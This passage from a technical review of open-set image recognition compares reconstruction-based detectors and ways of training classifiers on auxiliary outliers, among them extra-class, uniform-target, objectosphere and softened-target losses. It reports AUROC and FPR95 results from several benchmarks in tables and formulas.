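Bahavan and colleagues measured how Mixup and label smoothing changed the features, using the cosine between each unseen picture and the most similar known test picture, and the AUROC of feature length alone. On aircraft, Mixup lowered the average cosine from 0.75 to 0.67, so unseen pictures pointed in more distinct directions, but it also lowered the AUROC of length from 0.711 to 0.558. Label smoothing raised the cosine to 0.80 and the AUROC of length to 0.829. With both, the cosine was 0.72 and the AUROC of length was 0.850. The higher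 AUROC of length with label smoothing may help explain why Vaze and colleagues gained so much from it when they used the maximum logit, which also depends on length.

SpHOR's features also worked better with different scores. On cars, when the unseen classes were less similar to the known ones, cross-entropy with Mixup had an AUROC of only 0.728 using the distance to nearby training pictures, but 0.873 using the maximum logit. SpHOR reached 0.936 and 0.941. Cross-entropy's low distance result therefore comes more from a poor match between features and score than from missing information. When the unseen cars were more similar to the known ones, SpHOR's lead was about 0.094 with the distance score but only 0.008 with the maximum logit, so testing only distances would have greatly overstated how much better its features were.

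### Reconstructing the picture

Reconstruction addresses the loss of information more directly. To redraw a picture from its features, a network has to keep details that don't help identify the class, such as the colour of a truck or the shape of a cloud. Some of those details might distinguish an airplane from the known classes.

Reconstruction error alone is a poor detector of unseen classes in natural pictures. Garrepalli trained autoencoders on known classes and used the reconstruction error as the rejection score, expecting it to be higher for unfamiliar pictures. The AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 on handwritten digits but only 0.58 to 0.61 on CIFAR-10. Each dataset had just one split, but the difference is large. CIFAR-10 backgrounds are complex, and a pixel-by-pixel error may reflect them more than the object.

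Yoshihashi, You and colleagues (2018), in *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition*, trained a network, CROSR, to classify pictures in the usual way and also reconstruct them. Side branches compress the output of each of several layers into 32 numbers, and a decoder reconstructs the picture from these numbers. Training minimises the sum of the classification and reconstruction errors on known classes. The branches let the detector use details that later layers may discard.

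The detector joins the logits $y$ with the compressed numbers $r$ and measures the distance to the average of class $k$:

$$d_k(x) = \lVert [y(x),\, r(x)] - \mu_k \rVert.$$

It then applies Bendale and Boult's OpenMax method, which lowers a class's logit if the picture is unusually far from that class. Yoshihashi and colleagues tested networks trained on all of CIFAR-10, using resized ImageNet pictures as the unknown inputs. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the ten known classes and one unknown class, where 1 is perfect.

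| Network and training | Detector uses logits only | Detector also uses the compressed numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network, classification only | 0.684 | |
| Plain network, classification and reconstruction | 0.675 | 0.735 |
| DenseNet, classification only | 0.688 | |
| DenseNet, classification and reconstruction | 0.760 | 0.763 |

In the plain network, adding reconstruction to the training didn't help until the detector could use the new compressed features. Yoshihashi and colleagues drew this conclusion for natural images in general, but in one DenseNet test, reconstruction raised the score by 0.072 while the detector still used only logits. Letting the detector use the compressed features added another 0.003. Reconstruction can therefore also change the logits, though in two other DenseNet tests, which used LSUN images, the total gain was only 0.005 to 0.014.

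Compressing the side connections was important. In a similar network with uncompressed side connections, the score fell from 0.670 with logits alone to 0.631 when the detector also used the side features. The 32-number branches may have helped by adding fewer irrelevant directions to the distance.

The plain and reconstructing networks had the same basic architecture and similar accuracy on the known classes (93.4% and 93.0%), which makes the comparison fairer than one that uses figures from other papers. But the unknown pictures came from different collections than the known ones, so some of the extra information may have concerned resizing or image quality. On the TinyImageNet class split, where all pictures come from one collection, the improvement over older methods was within the error bars. The best of those older methods had an AUROC of 0.586, far below what Vaze and colleagues later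 achieved with cross-entropy.

Garrepalli's hybrid network tested whether reconstruction adds information. A ResNet34 classified CIFAR-10 pictures while a decoder reconstructed them from the same 512 features. The training loss was

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat x$ is the reconstructed picture and $\lambda$ sets the importance of reconstruction. The next table compares the hybrid with the ordinary network.

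| Dataset and detector | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy and reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, oracle detector | 0.905 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-10, maximum logit | 0.776 | 0.787 |
| CIFAR-10, local outlier factor | 0.443 | 0.443 |
| CIFAR-100, oracle detector | 0.789 | 0.825 |
| CIFAR-100, maximum logit | 0.717 | 0.724 |
| CIFAR-100, local outlier factor | 0.441 | 0.413 |

On CIFAR-10, the oracle detector gained 0.078 and the maximum logit only 0.011, which is within the margin of error. Reconstruction apparently gave the encoder information that a forest trained on labelled examples of the unseen classes could use, but the ordinary scores could not. Training does not push the last layer to give much weight to details that are useful only for reconstructing the image. The local outlier factor uses all the features, including the irrelevant ones.

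The size of the oracle's gain is uncertain because, as Dietterich cautioned, labelled test data guided the tuning. The cross-entropy network didn't have this advantage. Garrepalli used a weight of 0.9 on CIFAR-10 and 0.005 on CIFAR-100, so a value that suits one dataset may not suit another. Someone with only known-class pictures would have to choose the weight without the oracle's result, and the maximum logit would give little indication of whether the choice had preserved useful information about airplanes.

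## How unknown-class samples are used in training, and controlled tests of their effect

The losses compared so far use only known-class samples. The classifier of cats, dogs and trucks can also train on auxiliary outliers such as boats and bicycles. How much this helps it reject airplanes, which remain unseen, depends on how training uses the outliers and on what airplanes have in common with them.

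### Four ways to use the samples

The oldest way is to give the network one more output, "other", and train it with ordinary cross-entropy. With $z_{K+1}$ for the new logit, the loss for an outlier $x'$ is

$$L_{\text{other}}(x') = -z_{K+1} + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K+1} e^{z_j}.$$

The detector rejects a picture if the probability of "other" is high. Dhamija and colleagues objected that training an "other" class forces the features of all outliers into one region, whatever the outliers look like. The features of a toy dog and a bus, for example, would have to be close together and away from those of the dogs and trucks they resemble.

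Dhamija and colleagues dropped the extra output and trained the network to give an outlier equal probabilities for all known classes. They named this the entropic open-set loss:

$$L_{\text{unif}}(x') = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k = \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k.$$

In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) trained classifiers with the usual cross-entropy loss on images from known classes and added a loss term that trained them to assign equal probability to every known class on outliers. They gave the outlier term a weight of 0.5 in their image experiments.

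Suppose a boat picture gets logits of 4 for truck, 1 for cat and 0 for dog before exposure. The probabilities are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, and the uniform-target loss is 2.40. After exposure, the logits might be 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, which give probabilities of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27 and a loss of 1.11, close to the minimum of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. The maximum softmax probability falls from 0.94 to 0.40, so a detector can now reject the boat.

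Logits of 9, 9 and 9 would also reach the minimum, because the loss depends only on differences between logits. A detector that uses the maximum logit would then accept the boat. Dhamija and colleagues showed that if the last layer has no offsets, a feature vector of zero also minimises the loss, but they noted that other vectors can do so too, such as any vector perpendicular to all the class weights. They therefore added a penalty on the length of the features and named the result the objectosphere loss. A penalty of this kind has the form

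$$\lambda \max\{0,\; \xi - \lVert f(x)\rVert\}^2 \ \text{for known pictures}, \qquad \lambda \lVert f(x')\rVert^2 \ \text{for outliers},$$

where $\xi$ is the minimum length for known pictures and $\lambda$ is a weight. In the neural collapse example, a boat at $(0, 0, -1)$ already has equal logits, and the third coordinate records its hull. The penalty pulls it to $(0, 0, 0)$ and erases the hull. Dhamija and colleagues saw a possible advantage in this, since the network can spend its capacity on the known classes instead of on features specific to outliers.

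Researchers can also keep the outliers' own labels. If the known classes are cat, dog and truck and the outliers are boats and bicycles, the network learns all five classes, but the detector uses only the logits of the three known classes at test time. The encoder must then also learn to distinguish boats from bicycles. With ten known and 80 auxiliary classes, all equally common, the label carries 6.5 bits, compared with 3.3 for the known classes alone. Grouping all outliers into one "other" class adds at most one bit.

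The fourth use is to make outliers artificially and train on them with one of the losses above. One method blends a known picture with a real outlier and blends their targets in the same proportion. A picture that is 60% truck and 40% boat gets a target of 0.73 for truck and 0.13 each for cat and dog. Other methods need only known-class pictures and make the outliers with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce new pictures.

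### The first results

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned trained classifiers with outlier exposure for ten epochs. The outliers for the small-image classifiers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the web, and those for the others were ImageNet pictures from outside the usual thousand classes. The rejection score was the maximum softmax probability, and the table gives its average AUROC over test collections not used in training or tuning.

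| Known classes | Without outliers | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.665 | 0.906 |

The method also worked on text, improving a classifier of newsgroup posts from 0.827 to 0.977 after exposure to sentences from Wikipedia. Some of the gains were on inputs quite unlike the outliers used in training. The house-number classifier had seen only natural photographs as outliers, yet it could also detect emojis and letters from street signs as outliers.

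When pictures distorted with noise were used as outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and detected new kinds of input no better than before. The successful results may have a similar weakness, because the known and unseen pictures in these tests came from different collections. A network can lower its loss on web images by responding to how they were cropped or compressed, and some of that response may carry over to other unfamiliar collections without the network learning anything new about classes.

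Dhamija and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits, using Latin letters as outliers and characters from Devanagari, an Indian script, as unseen inputs. The network had only two features, so they could plot where each input fell. Without outliers in training, many Devanagari characters fell among the digits. When the network learned to put the Latin letters in an extra class, most Devanagari characters fell in that class's region, but many still overlapped with digits, some far from the origin, where the network was confident. The objectosphere loss separated Devanagari characters from digits much more clearly. *Raman spectroscopy in open world learning settings using the Objectosphere approach* (2021) compared this loss with the entropic open-set loss in a classifier that identifies 20 amino acids from the light they scatter. The objectosphere loss gave 89% fewer inconclusive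 results.

Training on early GAN-made outliers helped only a little. A method by Neal and others alters known pictures until they no longer belong to any class, then trains on them as an extra class. Its AUROC was 0.699 on the CIFAR-10 split and 0.586 on TinyImageNet, compared with 0.677 and 0.577 for the undertrained baseline of the time, according to *A novel network training approach for open set image recognition* (Hossain, Teng and colleagues, 2021).

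### What an extra class and uniform targets estimate

An extra class and uniform targets look like different requests to the network, but Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, showed that both lead it to estimate the same two quantities. One is $q(x)$, the probability that a picture comes from the known classes and not from the outliers. The other is $r_k(x)$, the probability of class $k$ if the picture is known. A perfectly trained network with an extra class outputs

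$$p_k = q\, r_k, \qquad p_{K+1} = 1 - q,$$

and a perfectly trained network with uniform targets outputs

$$p_k = q\, r_k + \frac{1-q}{K}.$$

The scores can still rank pictures differently. Suppose picture A has $q = 0.5$ and is almost certainly a truck if it belongs to a known class, with $r_{\text{truck}} = 0.9$. Picture B has $q = 0.6$ but could equally be a cat or a dog, so its largest $r_k$ is 0.5.

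| Score | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class, one minus the probability of "other" | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Extra class, largest known-class probability | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Uniform targets, largest probability | 0.62 | 0.43 |

The first score uses only $q$ and ranks B as more familiar than A. It is the best possible score if the test outliers come from the same source as the training outliers. The other two scores also use the classifier's certainty, which doesn't depend on the outliers, and they rank A as more familiar than B.

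For airplanes the weak point is $q$. Write $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ for the densities of known pictures and training outliers. If training uses equally many of each,

$$q(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + p_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

A picture of an airplane may have practically zero density under both distributions. The formula then becomes zero divided by zero, and the network's output is an extrapolation. Using uniform noise as the outlier source avoids a zero denominator, since noise can in principle produce any picture. But $q$ then only ranks pictures by their density under the known classes, and Bitterwolf and colleagues doubted that a network trained to separate natural pictures from noise learns much about other natural pictures.

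They trained the same architecture with each method, using OpenImages, a large collection of photographs, as the outliers. The table shows FPR95 in per cent.

| Known classes | Unseen pictures | No outliers | Uniform targets | Extra class, probability of "other" | Extra class, largest known probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 47.9 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 7.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 76.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 6.3 |
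| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 60.4 | 54.1 | 72.0 | 55.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 75.5 | 47.4 | 11.6 | 37.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.6 | 84.6 | 93.9 | 84.5 |

Exposure made detection of faces nearly perfect but helped little or not at all with the other CIFAR collection, which contains similar objects in the same format. When CIFAR-100 was the known collection, every method made detection of CIFAR-10 worse. The score that uses only $q$ did best on house numbers and worst on the near classes, which would be expected if $q$ had learned mostly what is peculiar to OpenImages.

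Results from a separate network trained only to tell CIFAR-10 from OpenImages support the same conclusion. It accepted 0.0% of new OpenImages pictures but 83.8% of CIFAR-100 pictures. OpenImages photographs had to be shrunk to CIFAR's small size, and traces of the shrinking may have been an easier cue than the objects themselves. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend training with an extra class and scoring inputs by their largest known-class probability as the safest choice when the unseen inputs can't be predicted, though they found that the methods differed little overall.

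### The argument against fully uniform targets

Uniform targets treat every outlier as equally unrelated to every known class. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AOE* that this discards useful information. In their example, the known classes are cats, dogs and trucks, and the outlier is a school bus. A bus is more like a truck than a cat, but with uniform targets the model's predictions for the bus ended up closer to those for cats.

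They define the separation margin as the average score of known pictures minus that of outliers, and prove that uniform targets shrink the differences between an outlier's logits. They then derive an upper bound on the margin. Moderate shrinking raises the bound, but another term lowers it, so they conclude that training should not flatten the predictions completely. The derivation doesn't quite establish this, because a lower upper bound need not mean a lower margin. Uniform predictions give the training outliers the lowest possible maximum softmax probability, so any harm must arise elsewhere, for instance if flattening the predictions for the bus also lowers the scores of trucks that look like it.

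Their method replaces the uniform target with a softened copy of the network's own prediction,

$$q_T = \text{softmax}(z/T),$$

where the temperature $T$ is learned during training and stays between 1 and 10. For the boat with logits of 4, 1 and 0, a temperature of 4 gives a target of 0.54 for truck, 0.26 for cat and 0.20 for dog. One part of the loss pulls the network's prediction towards this target, and another pulls the target towards uniformity. For an outlier on its own, both parts reach zero only at equal probabilities, so the method weakens the pressure towards uniformity more than it changes the goal.

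Wan and colleagues compared it with other uses of outliers on the same networks. The table gives AUROCs for near unseen classes. In ImageNet-200, 200 ImageNet classes are known and the other 800 are outliers.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, maximum softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.803 | 0.833 |
| Uniform targets | 0.948 | 0.883 | 0.845 |
| Extra class | 0.948 | 0.889 | 0.842 |
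| Known pictures mixed with outliers | 0.887 | 0.810 | 0.826 |
| Outliers altered to be harder | 0.948 | 0.866 | 0.832 |
| Softened targets | 0.956 | 0.883 | 0.856 |

Softened targets scored about 0.01 higher than uniform ones in two of the three cases and no higher in the third. On far unseen inputs, the gain for CIFAR-100 was larger, from 0.814 to 0.860. It isn't clear that preserved similarity explains these gains. Random targets can't encode that a bus resembles a truck, yet a control called Random-Soft, which apparently used soft targets chosen at random, reached 0.950 on near classes for CIFAR-10 and 0.884 for CIFAR-100.

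The large gains over training without outliers in the first two columns also need some caution, because the outliers and one of the two near test collections both came from TinyImageNet. Their classes didn't overlap, but the network could learn to recognise TinyImageNet images. On ImageNet-200, uniform targets added only 0.012.

### Changing the encoder or moving the boundary

Hossain and colleagues tested the case in which outliers can't affect the encoder. They trained a small residual network on six CIFAR-10 classes, froze it, and then trained a much smaller network on its features to separate images of those classes from auxiliary images. They took the auxiliary images from Caltech-256, a collection of 256 kinds of object, and removed every class that overlapped with the known or unseen ones. The detector had an AUROC of 0.93 on the four unseen CIFAR-10 classes.

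The detector learned from some outside classes and then had to reject others, which is a harder test than Garrepalli's oracle detector was given. The features of a classifier trained only on known classes evidently contained information that separates both groups of outside classes from the known ones, and training on outliers helped the detector find it. It is uncertain how much the outliers helped, because the well-trained classifier of Vaze and colleagues did about as well without them. The unseen pictures came from the same collection as the known ones, so the detector can't have rejected them merely by recognising a different collection.

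If training updates the encoder too, all four uses can change it. For an outlier with uniform targets, the derivative of the loss with respect to the features is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{unif}}}{\partial f} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(p_k - \frac{1}{K}\right) w_k.$$

For the boat before exposure, the coefficients are 0.60 for truck, −0.29 for cat and −0.32 for dog, so training moves its features away from the truck direction. As with ordinary cross-entropy, this movement stays in the plane of class differences, and training does not directly reward the final features for representing a hull.

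However, training indirectly rewards an earlier layer for responding to some difference between trucks and boats, because the encoder can't otherwise weaken its truck features for boats while keeping them strong for trucks. If the truck features come to depend on a cab above road wheels, they will also respond less to airplanes. Under the familiarity hypothesis, exposure would then make the familiar features more specific without the network learning anything about wings.

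An extra class adds the term $(p_{K+1} - 1)\,w_{K+1}$, which pulls outliers towards their own direction, which may lie outside the plane. The empty outputs in the neural collapse analysis had no samples, so they produced no such pull. Giving boats and bicycles separate labels adds a direction for each.

Bitterwolf and colleagues measured how training on outliers changes the encoder by giving one network two sets of outputs that shared only the encoder. The class outputs learned from known pictures with ordinary cross-entropy, while a single yes-or-no output learned to separate known pictures from outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the maximum softmax probability of the class outputs had an average FPR95 of 29.3%, compared with 53.0% for a network trained without outliers. The loss for the class outputs included no outliers, so the improvement must have come through the encoder.

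The effect of training on unknown-class samples was very uneven. FPR95 fell from 76.0% to 28.5% for faces, but only from 60.4% to 58.6% for CIFAR-100 images. With CIFAR-100 as the known dataset, the average hardly moved (67.6% to 67.2%), because a large improvement on classroom photographs offset a sharp deterioration on random noise, where FPR95 rose from 22.6% to 97.7%. The encoder changed considerably in both cases, but the change helped little with unknown classes close to the known ones.

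### Auxiliary classes with their own labels

Dietterich and Guyer ran the cleanest test of labelled auxiliary classes. They predicted from the familiarity hypothesis that training on more classes would produce more informative features, which would make missing features easier to detect. They picked ten CIFAR-100 classes at random as known and ten others as unseen, and used the remaining 80 as auxiliary classes. They trained one network on only the ten known classes, and another of the same architecture on all 90 known and auxiliary classes with ordinary cross-entropy. For both networks, the score was the maximum logit over the ten known classes. They repeated the experiment with five random splits.

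| Score | Ten known classes | Ten known and 80 auxiliary classes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.757 | 0.886 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.540 | 0.588 |

The gain of 0.129 in the maximum logit is several times the standard deviation across splits (about 0.035), and the ten unseen classes never appeared in training. This is good evidence that training on labelled outliers can help a model reject classes it has not seen.

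The comparison is weaker evidence about what caused the difference. CIFAR-100 has 500 training pictures per class, so the second network learned from 45,000 pictures and the first from 5,000. A network trained on nine times as much data may learn better edges, textures and shapes whatever the labels are. A control with 45,000 pictures of the ten known classes would separate the effect of more data from that of more classes. A second control, with uniform targets for the same 80 classes, would show what the labels add.

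All the pictures also came from one collection, so the network could not use a gap between sources as a shortcut. But this also makes the auxiliary classes unusually relevant to the unseen ones. CIFAR-100 arranges its classes in 20 groups of five, such as small mammals or household furniture. With a random split, an average of 3.2 of the other four classes in an unseen class's group are auxiliary classes. If hamsters are unseen, the network has probably learned to separate mice and squirrels from the known classes. Holding out whole groups would be a much harder test, and closer to the case of airplanes.

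The last layer may also explain part of the gain. Training with 80 additional classes lowers the logit for a known class such as "porcupine" on every auxiliary picture that resembles a porcupine. This could improve rejection even if the features stayed the same. One could test this by freezing the encoder trained on 90 classes, fitting a new last layer on only the ten known classes, and measuring the maximum logit again.

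Dietterich and Guyer did find that auxiliary training changed the features. Their average activation on known pictures rose from 0.34 to 0.51, and many of the 384 features became more specialised. In the ordinary network, every feature was active on at least 20% of the known pictures. After auxiliary training, five were active on at most 2%, while 20 were active on at least 70%. Unseen-class pictures still activated fewer features than known ones, so the detector was still responding to the absence of features.

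They had thought that richer training might help the network represent unseen classes better, which should have made distances more useful. But the Mahalanobis score was 0.588, so distances remained a poor guide. An oracle detector could test whether the encoder gained information about unseen classes, with an oracle representation as the upper limit.

### How many outliers it takes

Early experiments used huge outlier collections. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) examined how many outlier images are necessary. They studied a simpler task with a single known class. Each of 30 ImageNet classes served in turn as the known class, and the other 29 were unseen. The outliers came from ImageNet classes outside the usual thousand.

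An ordinary two-class network trained to separate the known class from all available outliers had an average AUROC of 0.977. The best earlier method without outliers had 0.916, and training on about 256 random outliers was enough to exceed that. More kinds of outlier generally helped, but even a single outlier class worked fairly well.

With fewer than about 32 outliers, another loss did better. It pulls known pictures towards the origin of feature space and pushes outliers away, the reverse of the objectosphere loss:

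$$\lVert f(x)\rVert^2 \ \text{for known pictures}, \qquad -\log\left(1 - e^{-\lVert f(x')\rVert^2}\right) \ \text{for outliers}.$$

The first term helps the network partly distinguish unusual samples before it sees any outliers, so it depends less on the few it gets. Liznerski and colleagues tested training with a single outlier and searched for the best and worst choices. On ten ImageNet classes, the best single picture gave this loss an AUROC of 0.793, though the search used test results that a real user wouldn't have. With the worst single picture, the ordinary two-class network scored 0.263, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

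A simple calculation shows why a few hundred outliers can go a long way. Take the earlier model in which known pictures scatter with a variance of 1 in each of 512 directions, and suppose boats lie a distance $\delta = 3$ away. A classifier that estimates the boat direction from $n$ boat pictures gets a direction whose cosine with the true one is about

$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\delta^2 + 512/n}}.$$

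This is 0.13 for one picture, 0.60 for 32 and 0.90 for 256. The corresponding AUROCs for new boats are 0.61, 0.90 and 0.97. After a few hundred pictures, adding more improves the results for boats only a little.

A small number of outliers isn't enough for every task. When Liznerski and colleagues treated all classes but one as known, which is closer to the open-set problem, the networks needed more outliers to do well. On photographs of textures and manufacturing defects, the number of random ImageNet pictures used as outliers hardly mattered. Such pictures contain little information about defects like a scratch on a screw, and the two-class network reached an AUROC of about 0.66 on the defects, compared with about 0.99 for a specialised method.

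### Outliers that misrepresent the unseen classes

A detector may also learn the wrong lesson from its outliers. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2021) is about this problem, in which the anomalies available for training don't represent those that turn up later. The model with 512 directions shows how it arises. Suppose airplanes also lie a distance of 3 from the known pictures, but at an angle $\theta$ to the boats. A classifier that has learned the boat direction perfectly then rejects airplanes with an AUROC of

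$$A = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta \cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

| Angle between boats and airplanes | AUROC for airplanes |
|---|---|
| 0° | 0.98 |
| 60° | 0.86 |
| 90° | 0.50 |
| 110° | 0.23 |

In the same model, a distance score that uses no outliers had an AUROC of 0.58. Training on boats therefore improves on that score if the angle is below about 85 degrees. This is a fairly weak requirement, which may be why outlier exposure so often helps. Beyond 90 degrees, the classifier has learned to treat the features of airplanes as evidence of a known class. Adding more boats can't fix that, but adding a second kind of outlier might.

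Hossain and colleagues found that the source of the outliers mattered. On the six-class CIFAR-10 split, outliers from Caltech-256, which includes many animals and vehicles, gave an AUROC of 0.93, while photographs of building interiors gave 0.84. They also recommended keeping only hard outliers, which the classifier assigns to a known class with a probability above about 0.8. Lowering the cutoff to 0.6 gave an AUROC of 0.79, but using all of Caltech-256 with no cutoff gave 0.90. It's hard to see why a mild selection should be so much worse than none, so the evidence for choosing hard outliers is weaker than the evidence for choosing relevant ones. Liznerski and colleagues even found that when only one outlier was available, pictures with colours similar to the known class were often among the worst choices.

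Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on two known CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, and an extra class made up of cups and skyscrapers. They then tested it on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes. The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to anything in the extra class.

Li and colleagues measured how similar classes are by using a language model to compare their names, which is a rough guide to how similar the pictures look. The model may place "mouse" close to "keyboard" because a mouse is also a computer device, although the pictures show the animal. The experiment also used only two outlier classes, so it can't show how well a broad collection would work. Its results are still consistent with those from OpenImages, where a very broad collection also did little to help reject classes close to the known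 ones.

The learned features may explain this result. A network trained to distinguish keyboards, porcupines, cups and skyscrapers can recognise porcupines by little more than their fur. Its training doesn't reward it for detecting quills, because the training data contain no other furry animals. A hamster has fur but none of the features of the extra class. Adding squirrels to the outliers would force the encoder to learn what distinguishes porcupines from other furry animals, which would probably also help it separate hamsters from porcupines, even without training on hamsters. Dietterich and Guyer's 80 auxiliary classes included many that were similar to the known classes.

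## Large benchmarks and applied tests of exposure

Most tests of auxiliary outliers described so far used small images and few known classes. Wang and colleagues tested outlier exposure, the method with uniform targets, on small and large benchmarks. Of the three training methods they compared, it did best on the small benchmarks, but on the large ones it mostly did worse than ordinary cross-entropy without outliers.

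### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

For the small benchmarks, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 or TinyImageNet classes. They used 300,000 random images as outliers and repeated the experiment with YFCC15M, a collection of about 15 million web photographs. The table gives AUROCs for the maximum logit. In the two CIFAR-100 rows, the four known classes come from CIFAR-10.

| Unseen pictures | No outliers | Random images | YFCC15M |
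|---|---|---|---|
| Six outside collections, average | 0.944 | 0.986 | 0.976 |
| Four held-out CIFAR-10 classes | 0.925 | 0.963 | 0.904 |
| Ten CIFAR-100 classes | 0.956 | 0.993 | 0.935 |
| Fifty CIFAR-100 classes | 0.918 | 0.987 | 0.893 |
| Held-out TinyImageNet classes | 0.813 | 0.802 | 0.814 |

Exposure to the random images brought scores close to perfect on the outside collections and on the CIFAR-100 classes. Exposure to YFCC15M also helped on the outside collections, but it gave worse results than no exposure on all three CIFAR class tests. Neither source helped on TinyImageNet.

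The gain also depended on the known classes. When all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 were known, training with the random images left the average AUROC on the six outside collections almost unchanged (0.796, compared with 0.797 without outliers), even though the pictures were small. Exposure raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.852 to 0.943 but lowered it for one set of resized scene photographs from 0.816 to 0.732.

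Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks and tested them on the Semantic Shift Benchmark. The outliers came from either YFCC15M or Places, a collection of scene photographs. Each cell lists the AUROC for unseen classes less similar to the known ones, followed by the AUROC for more similar ones.

| Known and unseen classes | No outliers | Places | YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.803 / 0.751 | 0.824 / 0.756 | 0.794 / 0.726 |
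| Birds | 0.883 / 0.793 | 0.792 / 0.738 | 0.752 / 0.703 |
| Cars | 0.940 / 0.822 | 0.910 / 0.787 | 0.840 / 0.713 |
| Aircraft | 0.907 / 0.826 | 0.884 / 0.792 | 0.742 / 0.666 |

The eight values in each column average 0.841, 0.810 and 0.742. The study's printed averages for the two exposed networks, 0.808 and 0.711, don't match its own figures. Exposure lowered the values most for birds, cars and aircraft. On ImageNet, the scene photographs helped a little, so dataset size can't be the whole explanation.

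A bird classifier can learn to give flat predictions for scene photographs by checking whether the picture contains a bird. That doesn't teach it how an unseen species differs from a known one. This would explain why exposure failed to help with birds, but not why it did harm.

### Distance between outliers and test pictures

Wang and colleagues attributed the difference between the scales to how closely the auxiliary outliers resembled the test pictures. They rescaled all feature vectors to length one, found the $K$ auxiliary outliers nearest to each unseen test picture, and averaged the distances. With $f_i$ for the features of test picture $i$, $a_{ik}$ for those of its $k$-th nearest outlier, and $n$ test pictures,

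$$D = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d(f_i, a_{ik}).$$

They also used a second measure, which compares the two distributions as a whole. By both measures, exposed networks were worse at detecting unseen pictures that were farther from the auxiliary outliers, in both the small and the large tests.

They then searched the known training pictures and the outliers together for each test picture's nearest neighbours. These were outliers for the small benchmarks but not consistently for the large ones, where many test pictures were apparently closer to the known classes than to the outliers the network had learned to reject.

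The neighbour search is weaker evidence than it looks because it used networks already trained with exposure. Such training pushes outliers away from the known classes and, if it works, moves pictures from unseen classes in the same direction. Closeness to the outliers could therefore result from successful detection as well as cause it. The explanation is still plausible because it agrees with the earlier calculation, in which outliers help only if they and the unseen classes differ from the known classes in a similar direction. It also fits the YFCC15M results, in which that much larger and more varied collection did worse than 300,000 better-matched images.

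### Separate scores for outlier classes and unseen classes

To show how much of what a network learned about its training outliers carries over to unseen classes, a benchmark must test on both. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) did this in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*. They used ImageNet's category hierarchy to divide its classes in three different ways into known classes, auxiliary classes (the training outliers) and unseen classes.

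| Protocol | Known | Auxiliary outliers | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Dogs | Other four-legged animals | Distant things such as devices, vehicles and food |
| Middle | Some hunting dogs | Other hunting dogs | Other four-legged animals |
| Hard | Classes from several groups | Other classes from the same groups | Still other classes from the same groups |

They trained ResNet-50 networks in three ways: without outliers, with an extra class for the outliers, and with the entropic open-set loss, which gives outliers uniform targets. They tested each network on new pictures of the auxiliary classes and, separately, on the unseen classes. For each of two scores, the maximum softmax probability and the maximum logit, the table gives AUROCs for the three training methods in the order above.

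| Protocol and test classes | Softmax score | Logit score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, auxiliary | 0.781 / 0.957 / 0.993 | 0.860 / 0.877 / 0.996 |
| Easy, unseen | 0.881 / 0.888 / 0.966 | 0.969 / 0.968 / 0.979 |
| Middle, auxiliary | 0.702 / 0.865 / 0.918 | 0.732 / 0.783 / 0.924 |
| Middle, unseen | 0.773 / 0.762 / 0.818 | 0.852 / 0.821 / 0.829 |
| Hard, auxiliary | 0.736 / 0.839 / 0.912 | 0.720 / 0.823 / 0.915 |
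| Hard, unseen | 0.801 / 0.810 / 0.834 | 0.836 / 0.849 / 0.834 |

With the softmax score, uniform targets raised the AUROC by 0.18 to 0.22 for the auxiliary classes, but only by 0.03 to 0.09 for the unseen ones. The extra class raised it by 0.10 to 0.18 for the auxiliary classes and changed it by at most 0.01 for the unseen ones.

With the maximum logit, even the small gain on unseen classes mostly disappears. Uniform targets changed the AUROC by +0.010, −0.023 and −0.002 on the three protocols. Switching from the softmax score to the maximum logit therefore provides some of the same improvement without exposure.

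A test that mixes auxiliary and unseen classes can also be misleading. If a benchmark used the hard protocol with equal numbers of pictures from each group, we can calculate from these figures that the logit's AUROC would rise from 0.778 to 0.874 with uniform targets, even though the network had become no better at rejecting classes it had never seen.

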